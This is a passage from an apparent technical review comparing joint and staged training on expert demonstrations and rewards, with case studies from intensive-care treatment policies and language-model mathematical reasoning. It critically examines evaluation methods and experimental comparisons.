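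One of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that the mortality estimate is unstable. Reward-LSTM had an estimated mortality of 0.184 when it used only the measurements that change over time. Adding diagnoses and personal details increased its overlap with doctors but raised its estimated mortality to 0.213. Wang and colleagues suspect that its fixed Q-values are responsible. Whatever the cause, a rise of 2.9 percentage points from adding information makes it hard to rely on the 4.5-point gap between SRL-RNN and the guardian.

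Wang and colleagues acknowledge that estimated mortality is not the same as mortality in a real clinic. They used it because other researchers did, and because evaluating treatment recommendations was an unsolved problem.

### What else differed

Even if mortality were measured perfectly, the comparison between the two designs would be unclear, because Reward-LSTM and SD3Q also learned from both signals and did not do as well as SRL-RNN. Reward-LSTM's estimated mortality was higher than the guardian's. SD3Q's was almost the same as the guardian's, but its choices overlapped far less with those of doctors. Joint training alone was therefore not enough to beat a guardian, and SRL-RNN's lead may be due as much to its actor-critic method or its recurrent network as to joint training.

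Wang and colleagues converted the guardian design into a deep network to make the comparison fairer. They don't say whether it had a recurrent network like SRL-RNN's or whether they tuned it as carefully. The earlier guardian designs also learned on-policy and produced numerical actions, whereas this test required learning from a fixed record and choosing among drugs.

More importantly, a guardian can't prevent harm in a fixed record, because none of the system's actions take effect. The guardian that Wang and colleagues tested was also the weakest kind, one that blends. A guardian that blocked known dangerous drug combinations might prevent serious harm while barely changing the average overlap. It could also check SRL-RNN's own prescriptions.

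A better test would use the same networks, data and amount of tuning for both designs, and change only where the expert's actions enter. It would also count dangerous prescriptions, which neither published measure does.

### Ventilation and sedation

In *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Ren and Dong (2020) applied the same joint objective to two other decisions in intensive care: whether to keep a patient on a ventilator, and which of four dose levels of the sedative propofol to give. They started from 8,860 MIMIC-III admissions and left out patients who were on a ventilator for less than a day or were not discharged from intensive care. The reward depended on stable vital signs, time on the ventilator and how well the patient did after coming off it.

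The test compared how often the joint actor and a reward-only actor-critic, which had no supervised signal, agreed with clinicians. For ventilation, the joint actor agreed 99.55% of the time and the reward-only actor 99.48%, a difference of 7 decisions in 10,000. But the joint actor learned faster, reaching 99% agreement after 20 rounds of training, compared with 60 for the reward-only actor.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the system makes a decision every ten minutes and its inputs include whether the patient is currently on the ventilator. For a patient who comes off after 24 hours, a rule that always repeated the last decision would be right 143 times out of 144, or 99.3%. The difficult decision is when to take the patient off, and overall agreement hardly measures that.

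Sedation is a better test, and the results are mixed. The joint actor and the reward-only actor each matched the clinicians' dose level 41.5% of the time. The joint actor's misses were smaller, with a mean squared error of 2.49 against 3.10. It also matched more often among patients who needed a ventilator more than once, 47% against 41%. However, the reward-only actor matched 34%, 35% and 41% of the time in the three groups that Yu and colleagues report separately. All three rates are below its overall 41.5%, which is hard to explain if those groups make up the test set.

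Yu and colleagues found that a system trained to match clinicians matched them better, as expected. They conclude that staying closer to the clinicians' strategy improves treatment, but their experiments don't show this because they didn't measure effects on patients.

### Judging a policy from other people's decisions

The general difficulty is to estimate how patients would have done under one policy from records of what happened under another. *Importance sampling* is the standard statistical answer. It gives each patient's history a weight, according to how likely the new policy was to make the same decisions as the doctors:

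$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}$$

Here π is the new policy and μ is the doctors' policy. If doctors choose a treatment half the time and the new policy always chooses it, that decision doubles the patient's weight. If the new policy never chooses it, the weight falls to zero and the patient contributes nothing to the estimate.

If a policy always chooses the same action in the same state, the share of patients whose treatment matches it throughout falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. For example, if the policy agrees with the doctors on 80% of decisions, a stay has 13 decisions, and disagreements are independent, only 5.5% of patients match throughout.

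Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found that real records can be worse. They trained a policy to choose fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were not typical. Only 167 patients could be used to evaluate even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action.

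This produces some absurd results. With one of the importance-sampling methods, never giving either treatment appeared to be the best policy. Its score counted only patients who received neither treatment, and they were at lower risk from the start.

Estimates from a learned model of the patients use more of the data, but they were far too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues calculated that the doctors' policy should have a value of about 30, on a scale where about 50 meant that nobody died. Their model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70. To reach that value, the policy would have had to save every patient and shorten the average stay by more than half. SRL-RNN's mortality estimate also depends on a learned model's predictions, so it may well have the same kind of error.

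A simpler method is to plot mortality against the difference between the doctor's treatment and the policy's. If fewer patients die when the two agree, the policy seems to be right. In Wang and colleagues' plot for SRL-RNN, mortality was only 1.6% where agreement was closest. Gottesman and colleagues made similar plots for their learned policy, a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. All three plots had the same shape, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

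Much of this happens because sicker patients get more treatment. In SRL-RNN's plot, the difference is the number of drugs on which the policy's list and the doctor's list disagree. If a policy prescribed nothing, that number would equal the number of drugs the patient received. The difference would therefore be smallest for the patients on the fewest drugs, many of whom were probably the least ill.

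Researchers continued to use the method after this criticism. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, studied patients waking from anaesthesia. Patients had more unstable breathing and circulation when clinicians differed from the model for longer, which Lee and colleagues count in the model's favour. But anaesthetists may depart from the usual timing because a patient is unstable.

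Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers who use hospital records to limit policies to treatments that doctors actually gave, and to keep them similar to what doctors do. Staying close to doctors leaves more patients whose histories can serve as evidence, which is a good reason to learn from expert actions, largely regardless of whether the expert is right. SRL-RNN gains little from this, though, because an exact match on 1,000 drugs for even one day must be rare.

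### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The best-known argument about these methods concerned the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment system published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the system's published results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment.

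Jeter and colleagues argued that the scoring ignored difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. If the AI system recommends something different from what the doctors did, the patient drops out of its score and the death doesn't count against it. They also trained their own version and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed too low for hours while the system recommended no treatment.

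Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the score for no treatment was meaningless because it covered only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have gotten its score this way, since it gave more vasopressors on average than the doctors did. They also objected that the example patient came from a different model, trained on a small part of the data, and that one patient proves nothing.

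The objections to the example are fair. The answer about scoring is only partly convincing, because it confirms that the method can rank a plainly harmful policy above doctors. A policy can benefit from a milder form of the same bias even if it doesn't resemble giving no treatment. The patients who matched Gottesman and colleagues' learned policy also had unusually short stays.

Komorowski and colleagues had more success in showing that the AI Clinician stayed within medical practice. It could recommend only treatments that doctors gave reasonably often, and in 513 of the 750 states doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, at most 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommendation. They also simulated patients in their model under the doctors' policy, which gave a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% among real patients. This is a good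 check of the model for treatments that doctors usually give, but it does not test the AI Clinician's own choices.

The two sides agreed more about what should happen next. Komorowski and colleagues called the system a proof of concept, far from ready to direct treatment, and wanted tests on new patients before any clinical use. Three of them had also worked on Gottesman and colleagues' paper.

A later ventilator system clearly illustrates the underlying problem. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (Peine, Hallawa and colleagues, 2021) presented two patients who had died, which meant a reward of −100 for each. Under the system's recommended settings, the same patients earned +96 and +98. These positive rewards are predictions that both men would have lived, and the records contain no way to check them.

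### Newer systems and better checks

Some later researchers have tried to make the estimates more reliable. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, trained 69,120 models to choose ventilator settings for patients with COVID-19. They tested each model with and without a rule that allowed only small changes to the current settings. Of the 138,240 resulting policies, 17,182 scored well. They then changed the balance between short-term measurements and final outcomes in the reward used for scoring, and 44% of those policies scored poorly. This check can eliminate policies whose scores depend heavily on that balance, but a policy that passes may still work badly for patients.

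Researchers still use both designs. *From Black Box to Bedside* (Lan, Yu and Charles) adds a behaviour-cloning term to deep Q-networks for sepsis, then converts the result into a small, readable decision tree. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) blends a policy trained by advantage-weighted imitation with a separate policy built from decision trees. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support via Digital Twin* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) describes a system that keeps its policy close to past treatment, checks each action for safety and asks an expert when it is uncertain. The paper tests the system only on simulated patients.

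*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes a way to control how far a policy departs from clinicians' actions. One model learns only to imitate clinicians. Every four hours it samples N treatments, and a critic picks one for a clinician to review. If the imitating model gives a treatment a probability of 1% and N is 10, the treatment has a 9.6% chance of being among the proposals, so the critic can't pick it more often than that, however badly it overrates the treatment. With N at 100, the limit rises to 63%.

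The gains in such work tend to be small and uncertain. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, used a very light penalty for moving away from clinicians and estimated the return in three ways:

| Method of estimation | Learned policy | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation (a new critic trained to judge the finished policy) | 18.42 | 17.76 |
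| Weighted doubly robust (importance sampling combined with a model) | 17.80 | 17.50 |

The learned policy is ahead each time, which is mildly encouraging. But if the three methods use the same scale, their estimates of the clinicians' return differ by more than 9 points, while the policy's largest gain is 0.66. Purwanti and colleagues call for further tests with patients or simulators.

Simulators avoid the problem of matching histories. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MedGym, in which a policy learns from a fixed record and then treats simulated patients, whose condition responds to each choice. Researchers can then see what happens after an unusual treatment, provided that the simulator models its effects accurately.

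### Trials with patients

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) provide much stronger clinical evidence in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, though on an easier problem than intensive care. They randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes at three centres in China to insulin doses either recommended by an AI system or chosen by specialists with more than ten years' experience. The trial lasted five days and excluded people with acute complications of diabetes or severe heart, liver or kidney disease.

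Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in the target glucose range, against 73.6% in the specialists' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Ying and colleagues had decided in advance that the system would count as no worse than the specialists if the whole interval was above −6 points, which it was. The interval includes zero, so the trial does not show that the system was better. Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia, and time with low glucose was similar.

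These measurements come from patients who received the recommended doses, so they avoid the problems of judging a policy from old records. But they don't show whether joint training works, because Ying and colleagues' report of the trial does not describe the system as using reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, warns that "AI-assisted" covers many methods in this field.

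RL-DITR, the insulin system from a different Wang and colleagues, does train one actor on both signals. In the 16-patient trial described earlier, average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, but the trial had no comparison group, so hospital meals and closer attention could explain some of the fall.

In both trials, a doctor also served as a guardian who reviewed the recommendations and could change them. In Ying and colleagues' trial, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. The doses may have been good enough that the doctors rarely needed to step in, or the doctors may have come to trust the system and checked it less carefully. It's impossible to tell which from the acceptance rate alone.

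## Both signals at once, or the expert first and rewards afterwards

Anyone who trains a policy on both signals also has to decide when to use each one. Some methods copy the expert first and turn to rewards once the policy is competent. Others, such as SRL-RNN, use both signals throughout training. ReBRAC-v2 falls in between: its actor trains only by cloning for the first 100,000 updates, then uses both signals.

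The argument for copying the expert first is that a policy that never succeeds learns little from rewards, and that an untrained critic's estimates are misleading. The argument for using both signals at once is that a policy doesn't improve on the expert while it is only copying, and that later training on rewards alone can undo what it learned from the expert.

### The ship-steering test

Rosenstein and Barto compared the two approaches in their ship simulation. The supervisor steers straight at the goal and takes 1,111 seconds, while the best route takes 536.6 seconds.

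In one version, both signals were available throughout, and the actor gained control separately in each stretch of water. The actor's share of control, k, started at 0 everywhere. Each trial that passed through a stretch raised k there by about 0.02, so the actor had full control there after roughly 50 visits. If the ship stopped visiting a stretch, k slowly fell there. The supervised weight was 1 − k, so it fell at the same rate as the supervisor's share of control.

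In the other version, the supervisor steered for the first 1,000 trials while the actor copied it and the critic learned the value of each position. After that, k was 1 everywhere and the actor learned from rewards alone.

Both versions improved quickly during the first 100 trials of reinforcement learning, then approached the best route more slowly. The version with 1,000 copying trials did much better counting from the start of reinforcement learning, but worse when Rosenstein and Barto added up the reward over all the trials, including those 1,000.

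The reward is −1 per second, so total reward is the negative of total sailing time. Suppose the two-stage learner's 1,000 copying trials take 1,000 seconds each, while the mixed learner averages 700 seconds over its first 1,000 trials. The two-stage learner is then 300,000 seconds behind. If it is 50 seconds faster per trial from then on, it needs another 6,000 trials to catch up.

The right measure depends on whether the copying stage does any harm. Hospital records already exist, so cloning a policy from them doesn't delay anyone's treatment, and it makes sense to judge only what happens afterwards. If a mediocre expert has to control a real system during the copying stage, the measure should also count the poor results of those trials.

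The comparison also isn't quite even, because the two-stage learner had 1,000 additional trials. Those trials started from random positions, so it had practised in parts of the water that the mixed learner may rarely have entered. Neither measure accounts for risk. The copying stage is very safe because the supervisor always arrives, but the actor then takes over everywhere at once. In the gradual version, the actor never has full control of a stretch it has hardly seen, which seems better when a single bad trial could do serious harm.

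### Why language models usually copy first

Most recent work on the order of the two signals concerns language models. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which is the same method as behaviour cloning, trains the model to reproduce example answers, with cross-entropy on each token. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers and earns a reward for good ones. For mathematics, a program can check whether the final answer is correct, so the reward is usually 1 or 0.

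A popular algorithm for this stage, GRPO, has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. A model that can't solve a problem at all therefore learns nothing from rewards on that problem, however many times it tries. SFT can help because the expert's answer contains steps that the model would hardly ever have written.

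*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) traces the current standard recipe to DeepSeek-R1, an open model for mathematical and scientific reasoning. Its developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured answers that mixed languages. A short stage of SFT beforehand fixed these problems and improved the results.

The two stages were never completely separate. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) learned from human demonstrations first and rewards second. But Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning objective also included a likelihood term for ordinary pretraining text, to limit drops in performance on public benchmarks. This is an early joint objective, although its supervised part used general text rather than expert answers.

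According to Hu and colleagues, reinforcement learning can repair some of the harm that SFT does to a model's performance outside its training material, but not all of it once the model has overfitted the examples.

In *SRFT*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument for mixing the two signals. They measured how far models moved from their starting point by comparing the models' token probabilities. SFT moved the model a long way, and reinforcement learning then moved it partly back. When reinforcement learning began after 350 steps of SFT, performance fell for a while, and they suspect the model was forgetting some of what it had copied.

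Fu and colleagues also tried the reverse order, with reinforcement learning before SFT, which few people defend. On five mathematics benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 34.0 and a model trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 49.4. Adding SFT afterwards lowered the average to 37.4, or 38.3 with a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy. SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 52.5.

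### Methods that mix the signals

Several methods from 2025 use the same starting model and training data, which makes them easier to compare. The model is usually Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was pretrained on a lot of mathematics. The training set has about 46,000 mathematics problems, each with a solution by DeepSeek-R1, which serves as the expert.

LUFFY adds the expert's solution to the group of answers that the model wrote itself. Suppose the model fails eight times and the expert's solution is correct. The mean reward of the nine answers is 0.11, so the expert's solution gets an advantage of 2.83 and each failed attempt gets −0.35. The model can therefore learn from rewards even on a problem it has never solved.

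According to Fu and colleagues, UFT instead gives the model hints taken from partial expert solutions, which make a successful attempt more likely.

Fu and colleagues' own method, SRFT, uses four losses at every update:

$$L = w_{\text{SFT}}\,L_{\text{copy}} + L_{\text{expert}} + w_{\text{RL}}\,L_{\text{correct}} + L_{\text{wrong}}$$

The first is ordinary SFT on the expert's solution. The second treats that solution as another answer in the group, as LUFFY does. The last two come from the model's own attempts, and they raise the probability of correct answers and lower that of wrong ones. The two weights depend on the model's entropy H, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

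$$w_{\text{SFT}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}, \qquad w_{\text{RL}} = 0.1\,e^{H}$$

As the model becomes less certain and its entropy rises from 0.2 to 1, the weight on copying the expert falls from 0.41 to 0.18, and the weight on learning from its own successes rises from 0.12 to 0.27. Fu and colleagues' reason is that strong imitation can damage an uncertain model when the expert's style is far from its own.

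In the main comparison, SRFT averaged 59.5 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.5 for LUFFY and 54.5 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract gives SRFT's average as 59.1 because it uses a different score for one benchmark.

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, use a much simpler rule. Their method, Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), has the model attempt each question eight times and calculates P, the share of correct answers. The loss for that question is

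$$L = \begin{cases} L_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } P \le \gamma \\ L_{\text{RL}} & \text{if } P > \gamma \end{cases}$$

The HPT researchers set the threshold γ to 0 for the Qwen models, so these models copy the expert only on questions they got wrong all eight times. For Llama-3.1-8B, a general model that is weaker at mathematics, they set γ to 2/8. HPT averaged 52.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, against 49.8 for LUFFY and 46.5 for SFT followed by GRPO. The researchers had to write their own version of SRFT because the code was not public, and it averaged 44.2. The scores reported for Fu and colleagues' model on the same six benchmarks average 53.2.

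Lv and colleagues also tested whether HPT should learn from the expert's solutions by imitation or by off-policy reinforcement learning. They used a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| What the model does with the expert's solution | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Imitation (HPT) | 41.9 |
| Imitation and off-policy reinforcement learning, weighted 0.1 to 1 | 40.3 |
| Off-policy reinforcement learning, as in LUFFY | 38.1 |

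A possible reason is that imitation pushes hard on expert tokens to which the model gives a low probability. The gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so for a token with a probability of 0.01, the division makes the push 100 times as strong. Off-policy methods such as LUFFY and SRFT don't have the token's probability under the expert's own policy, so they divide by 1 in place of it. The unlikely tokens, which the model most needs to learn, then get a very weak push. LUFFY also reshapes these weights, but in Lv and colleagues' test this was not enough to match imitation.

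Google's *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead turns similarity to the expert's steps into a reward. Converting a supervised task into a reward task can be useful on difficult problems, though Barto and Dietterich thought it hard to see why anyone would do it. When every final answer is wrong, a reward for correct answers can't distinguish between the attempts, but a similarity score can still rank a step that is 60% like the expert's above one that is 30% like it. However, a step better than the expert's also loses reward for being different. The method did best as a first stage, followed by ordinary rewards for correct answers.

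### When the gradients oppose each other

Lv and colleagues argue that SFT and reinforcement learning have no intrinsic conflict, because both follow from one objective:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] - \mu\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{expert}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second penalises the model for moving away from the expert, and μ sets the size of the penalty. The gradient of J is the reinforcement learning gradient plus μ times the SFT gradient, so a single training step can use both.

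This is correct, but the two gradients can still point in different directions, because any two objectives can be added into a single objective, even opposing ones.

Take a model with only two parameters. Raising the first makes its solutions shorter, and raising the second makes it check its work more often. Suppose shorter solutions currently earn more reward, while the expert writes long ones, and both signals favour checking. The gradients might be

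$$g_{\text{reward}} = (3,\ 1), \qquad g_{\text{expert}} = (-2,\ 2)$$

Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4. The negative result means that they conflict, so a small step along either gradient makes the other objective worse. A joint step adds them in the proportions 1 − w and w:

| Supervised weight w | Joint step | Effect on reward | Effect on imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
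| 0.2 | (2.0, 1.2) | +7.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1.5) | +3.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.8 | (−1.0, 1.8) | −1.2 | +5.6 |

The effects are per unit of step size, for a small step. At a weight of 0.5, the model improves on both objectives even though the gradients conflict, because their opposing effects on length mostly cancel and their shared effect on checking remains. At 0.2 it becomes less like the expert, and at 0.8 it earns less reward.

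Some conflict between the two signals is inevitable in joint training. At the actor's best compromise, the two weighted gradients are equal and opposite, as in the earlier example where an expert's action of 1 and a critic's peak of 3 produced an action of 2. Training in separate stages doesn't remove the conflict. The first stage lengthens the solutions and the second shortens them, so the result depends on when the second stage stops.

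Conflict between the two signals can substantially reduce performance when both use the same few examples. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model only 128 expert solutions, along with many problems that had answers but no solutions. HPT averaged 38.8 on six benchmarks when it used the 128 problems only for imitation. When it also used them for reinforcement learning, its performance dropped abruptly during training and finished at 32.0. The same change lowered the score of ReLIFT, which alternates between the two kinds of training, from 40.5 to 38.2. Yan and colleagues suspect that the model had already overfitted those problems through rewards, and that imitation then shifted it too quickly.

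Under HPT's rule, each question contributes either an imitation gradient or a reward gradient at each step, which avoids the most direct conflict between the two. But the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training it to copy the expert on one can still change how it answers another.

### A fault in the comparison

The reported advantage of mixed methods depends on how well researchers ran the two-stage recipe. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that many of the comparisons used a faulty version of SFT.

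The main fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used software library for training large models. To save memory, training programs split a batch of examples into smaller parts and add up their gradients before updating the model. In one common configuration, the update used only the gradients from the first part, so the model learned nothing from the other expert solutions in the batch. The mixed methods ran on different software, so the fault affected only the SFT models they were compared with.

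A second fault, in another program called OpenRLHF, caused the program to average the loss incorrectly. Suppose one part of a batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The average over all the tokens is 1.1, but OpenRLHF would average the two averages and get 1.5, giving tokens in the smaller part far too much influence.

Limozin and colleagues corrected the faults one at a time and measured SFT alone on six benchmarks. The average rose from 48.3 to 53.4 with the first correction and to 54.0 with both. SFT with an independent program that lacked the DeepSpeed fault averaged 53.8, which is good evidence that the corrected version works correctly. SRFT's comparison had a different weakness, in its SFT settings. When Limozin and colleagues trained an SFT model with the settings that Fu and colleagues reported, including a learning rate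 a tenth of the one other researchers used, it averaged 48.3.

They then ran the full two-stage recipe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared it with the mixed methods on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Average | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | Three new runs |
| SRFT | 53.2 | Published |
| HPT | 52.7 | Published |
| SFT alone | 52.2 | Three new runs |
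| LUFFY | 50.1 | Published |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | One new run |
| LUFFY | 46.3 | One new run |

The difference was much larger with Llama-3.1-8B. On the benchmarks that all the methods had reported, the two-stage recipe averaged 43.7, compared with 33.9 for SFT alone and 21.5 for HPT, the best mixed method. After SFT, the Llama model started reinforcement learning with about 60% of the possible training reward, while the mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly. This is expected from how GRPO works.

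The two-stage model still beat the mixed methods on the mathematics benchmarks, with less computation, when Limozin and colleagues reduced its reinforcement learning from 500 steps to 50. They tested this shorter version because the original had gone through SFT before its 500 steps, so extra training alone might have explained its advantage.

The evidence is strong but has some gaps. Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each, and LUFFY's new score was well below its published one. The other scores came from papers that may have used different grading. SRFT also kept a lead on three benchmarks outside mathematics, averaging 62.5 against 59.9. The mixed methods started from a model without SFT, so the comparison doesn't show whether some imitation during the second stage would improve the two-stage recipe.

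Careless comparisons can also make reinforcement learning without an expert look worse than it is. When Yan and colleagues raised the learning rate for plain reinforcement learning from 1e-6 to 5e-6, it did about as well as ReLIFT with the full set of expert solutions.

### Mixing over the whole of training

The best recent evidence for mixing comes from Song and colleagues, who changed the reinforcement learning rule so that it has the same form as imitation. The model writes several answers and learns to reproduce only the correct ones. Each correct answer has a weight of 1 divided by the share of answers that were correct, so if two of eight are correct, each counts four times. An expert's solution is then another example in the same loss, and the balance between the two signals depends on how much of each kind of text the model trains on.

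They trained a small model of 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text, and then on logic puzzles. The expert examples were solutions that a program had generated for some of the puzzles. In the staged version, the model trained on general text, then on the solutions, and then from rewards. In the mixed version, the last part of the general text already included the solutions, which remained in use throughout reinforcement learning.

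The best mixed versions finished with higher accuracy than the best staged version, both on the puzzle sizes used in training and on larger ones. However, staged training was more accurate on the training sizes with a medium amount of computation. On the larger puzzles, mixed training was more accurate at almost every amount of computation.

Just before reinforcement learning began, a staged model did better than every mixed model on the easier puzzles, but the best mixed models had overtaken it by the end. As with the ship, the ranking depends on when one measures, though this time the later measurement favors the mixed learner.

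Song and colleagues' findings conflict less with those of Limozin and colleagues than they might seem to. Song and colleagues' mixed models had already been trained on many expert solutions before reinforcement learning began, so they didn't start it with almost no correct answers. The experiments largely tested whether to keep using the expert's examples after that point, rather than whether to give an untrained model both signals from the start.

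The results were also less clear with a larger model of 0.76 billion parameters and more realistic data, which included web text, code and mathematics. Adding up to 5% of this data during reinforcement learning left accuracy in mathematics about the same or very slightly lower. The main benefits were in other areas, such as learning to write code afterwards. Both models are very small by current standards, and Song and colleagues don't claim that one mixture is best for every purpose.

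### Fixed, decaying and performance-based weights

If the expert's influence should change during training, the method needs a rule for when and by how much. A fixed weight on imitating the expert is simplest, but a weight that suits a policy early in training will probably hold it back once it has become better than the expert.

An alternative is to reduce the imitation weight on a schedule. In *Improving TD3-BC*, Beeson and Montana (2022) trained policies with TD3+BC as usual, then continued training on the same data with a weaker constraint to stay close to the recorded actions. They report that the resulting policies outperformed the originals.

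Whether lowering w is wise depends on the critic's accuracy. In the earlier example with the expert's action at 1 and the critic's peak at 3, reducing w from 0.5 to 0.2 moves the actor from 2 to 2.6. If the critic's peak is wrongly at 9, the same change moves the actor from 5 to 7.4. Offline learning provides no new data about unrecorded actions while the constraint loosens, so the critic may still be wrong about them. With new interaction, bad results may correct it.

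Song and colleagues compared four schedules that all used an average of 0.5% non-reward data. The amount stayed constant, fell steadily, rose steadily, or fell to zero halfway through. Results in mathematics were similar for all four, so the exact schedule may not matter much for the main task. Stopping halfway gave better coding accuracy than a constant amount, but the model then became somewhat worse at predicting text like the non-reward data.

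A schedule reduces the expert's influence over time, even if the learner has made no progress. Weights based on performance avoid this. The ship's supervisor lost influence only where the actor had practised, though practice doesn't guarantee skill. HPT bases the weights directly on the learner's success, so the weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model kept copying the expert for longer than the 7-billion-parameter model, without needing a separate schedule.

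Yan and colleagues' method, FEST, reduces the weight as the model comes to prefer the expert's solution to its own. For each of the 128 problems with an expert solution, let d be how much training has raised the log-probability of the expert's solution, minus how much it has raised that of the model's own attempt. The weight on that example is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

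At the start d is 0, so the weight is 0.5β. When βd reaches 3, the weight falls to about 0.05β, and the model has almost stopped learning from that example. This limits overfitting when training repeats the same few solutions. The update also pushes the model away from its own attempt, with the same weight.

One version of FEST averaged 42.4 on the six benchmarks, compared with 39.8 for rewards alone. Imitation with a decaying weight, but without the push away from the model's own attempts, scored 39.9, so the decay added almost nothing. Imitation with a fixed weight scored 37.3, below rewards alone, but the fixed-weight run used the full set of expert solutions instead of 128, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weight.

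Fu and colleagues' test of SRFT has a similar problem. They replaced the changing imitation weight with a constant of 1, and the average fell from 59.1 to 55.1. They take this as support for weights that depend on entropy. But the original weight can never exceed 0.5, so the replacement also at least doubled the weight on imitation. A constant of 0.3 might have done as well as the changing weight.

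SRFT and HPT can also adjust the weight on copying the expert in opposite directions. A model that can't solve a problem will often be uncertain about the next token, and SRFT then gives copying less weight, while HPT trains the model only by copying. Uncertainty and failure don't always coincide, since a model can be confident and wrong, but HPT's rule fits better with the usual reason for having an expert, which is to help when the learner can't succeed alone.

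Even so, more copying lowered the average score. When Lv and colleagues raised HPT's threshold so that the 1.5-billion-parameter model also copied on questions it had solved once in eight attempts, its average fell from 41.9 to 38.7. With a threshold of two in eight, the average was 39.0.

That result is hard to carry over to tasks where failures are dangerous. With the threshold at zero, the model stops copying the expert as soon as one attempt in eight succeeds, even if the other seven fail. In mathematics, a wrong answer wastes only a little computing time, and the seven failures are useful for learning. A doctor would want a dosing policy to keep copying until failures were very rare. A doctor also can't give the same patient eight different doses and count the good outcomes, so a policy trained on hospital records would have to rely on a critic's estimate of how often it succeeds.

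## On-policy or off-policy learning for low-risk behaviour

Supporters of on-policy learning think it is less risky because the learner observes what its actions lead to, whereas a learner that only has hospital records must estimate this. On-policy data always covers what the current policy does, including its mistakes, so the critic is most accurate about the actions the policy takes.

Supporters of off-policy learning reply that the mistakes a policy makes during on-policy training affect real people. If experts have already recorded thousands of decisions, a policy can learn from them without harming anyone while it is still bad at the task. Both arguments are sound, but this one concerns the people affected during training, while the argument for on-policy learning concerns those affected once the policy is in use.

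### A walk along a cliff

The standard example in favour of on-policy learning comes from a textbook chapter, *Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). A learner crosses a grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the learner back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cells just above the cliff and takes 13 steps, while the route along the top row takes 17.

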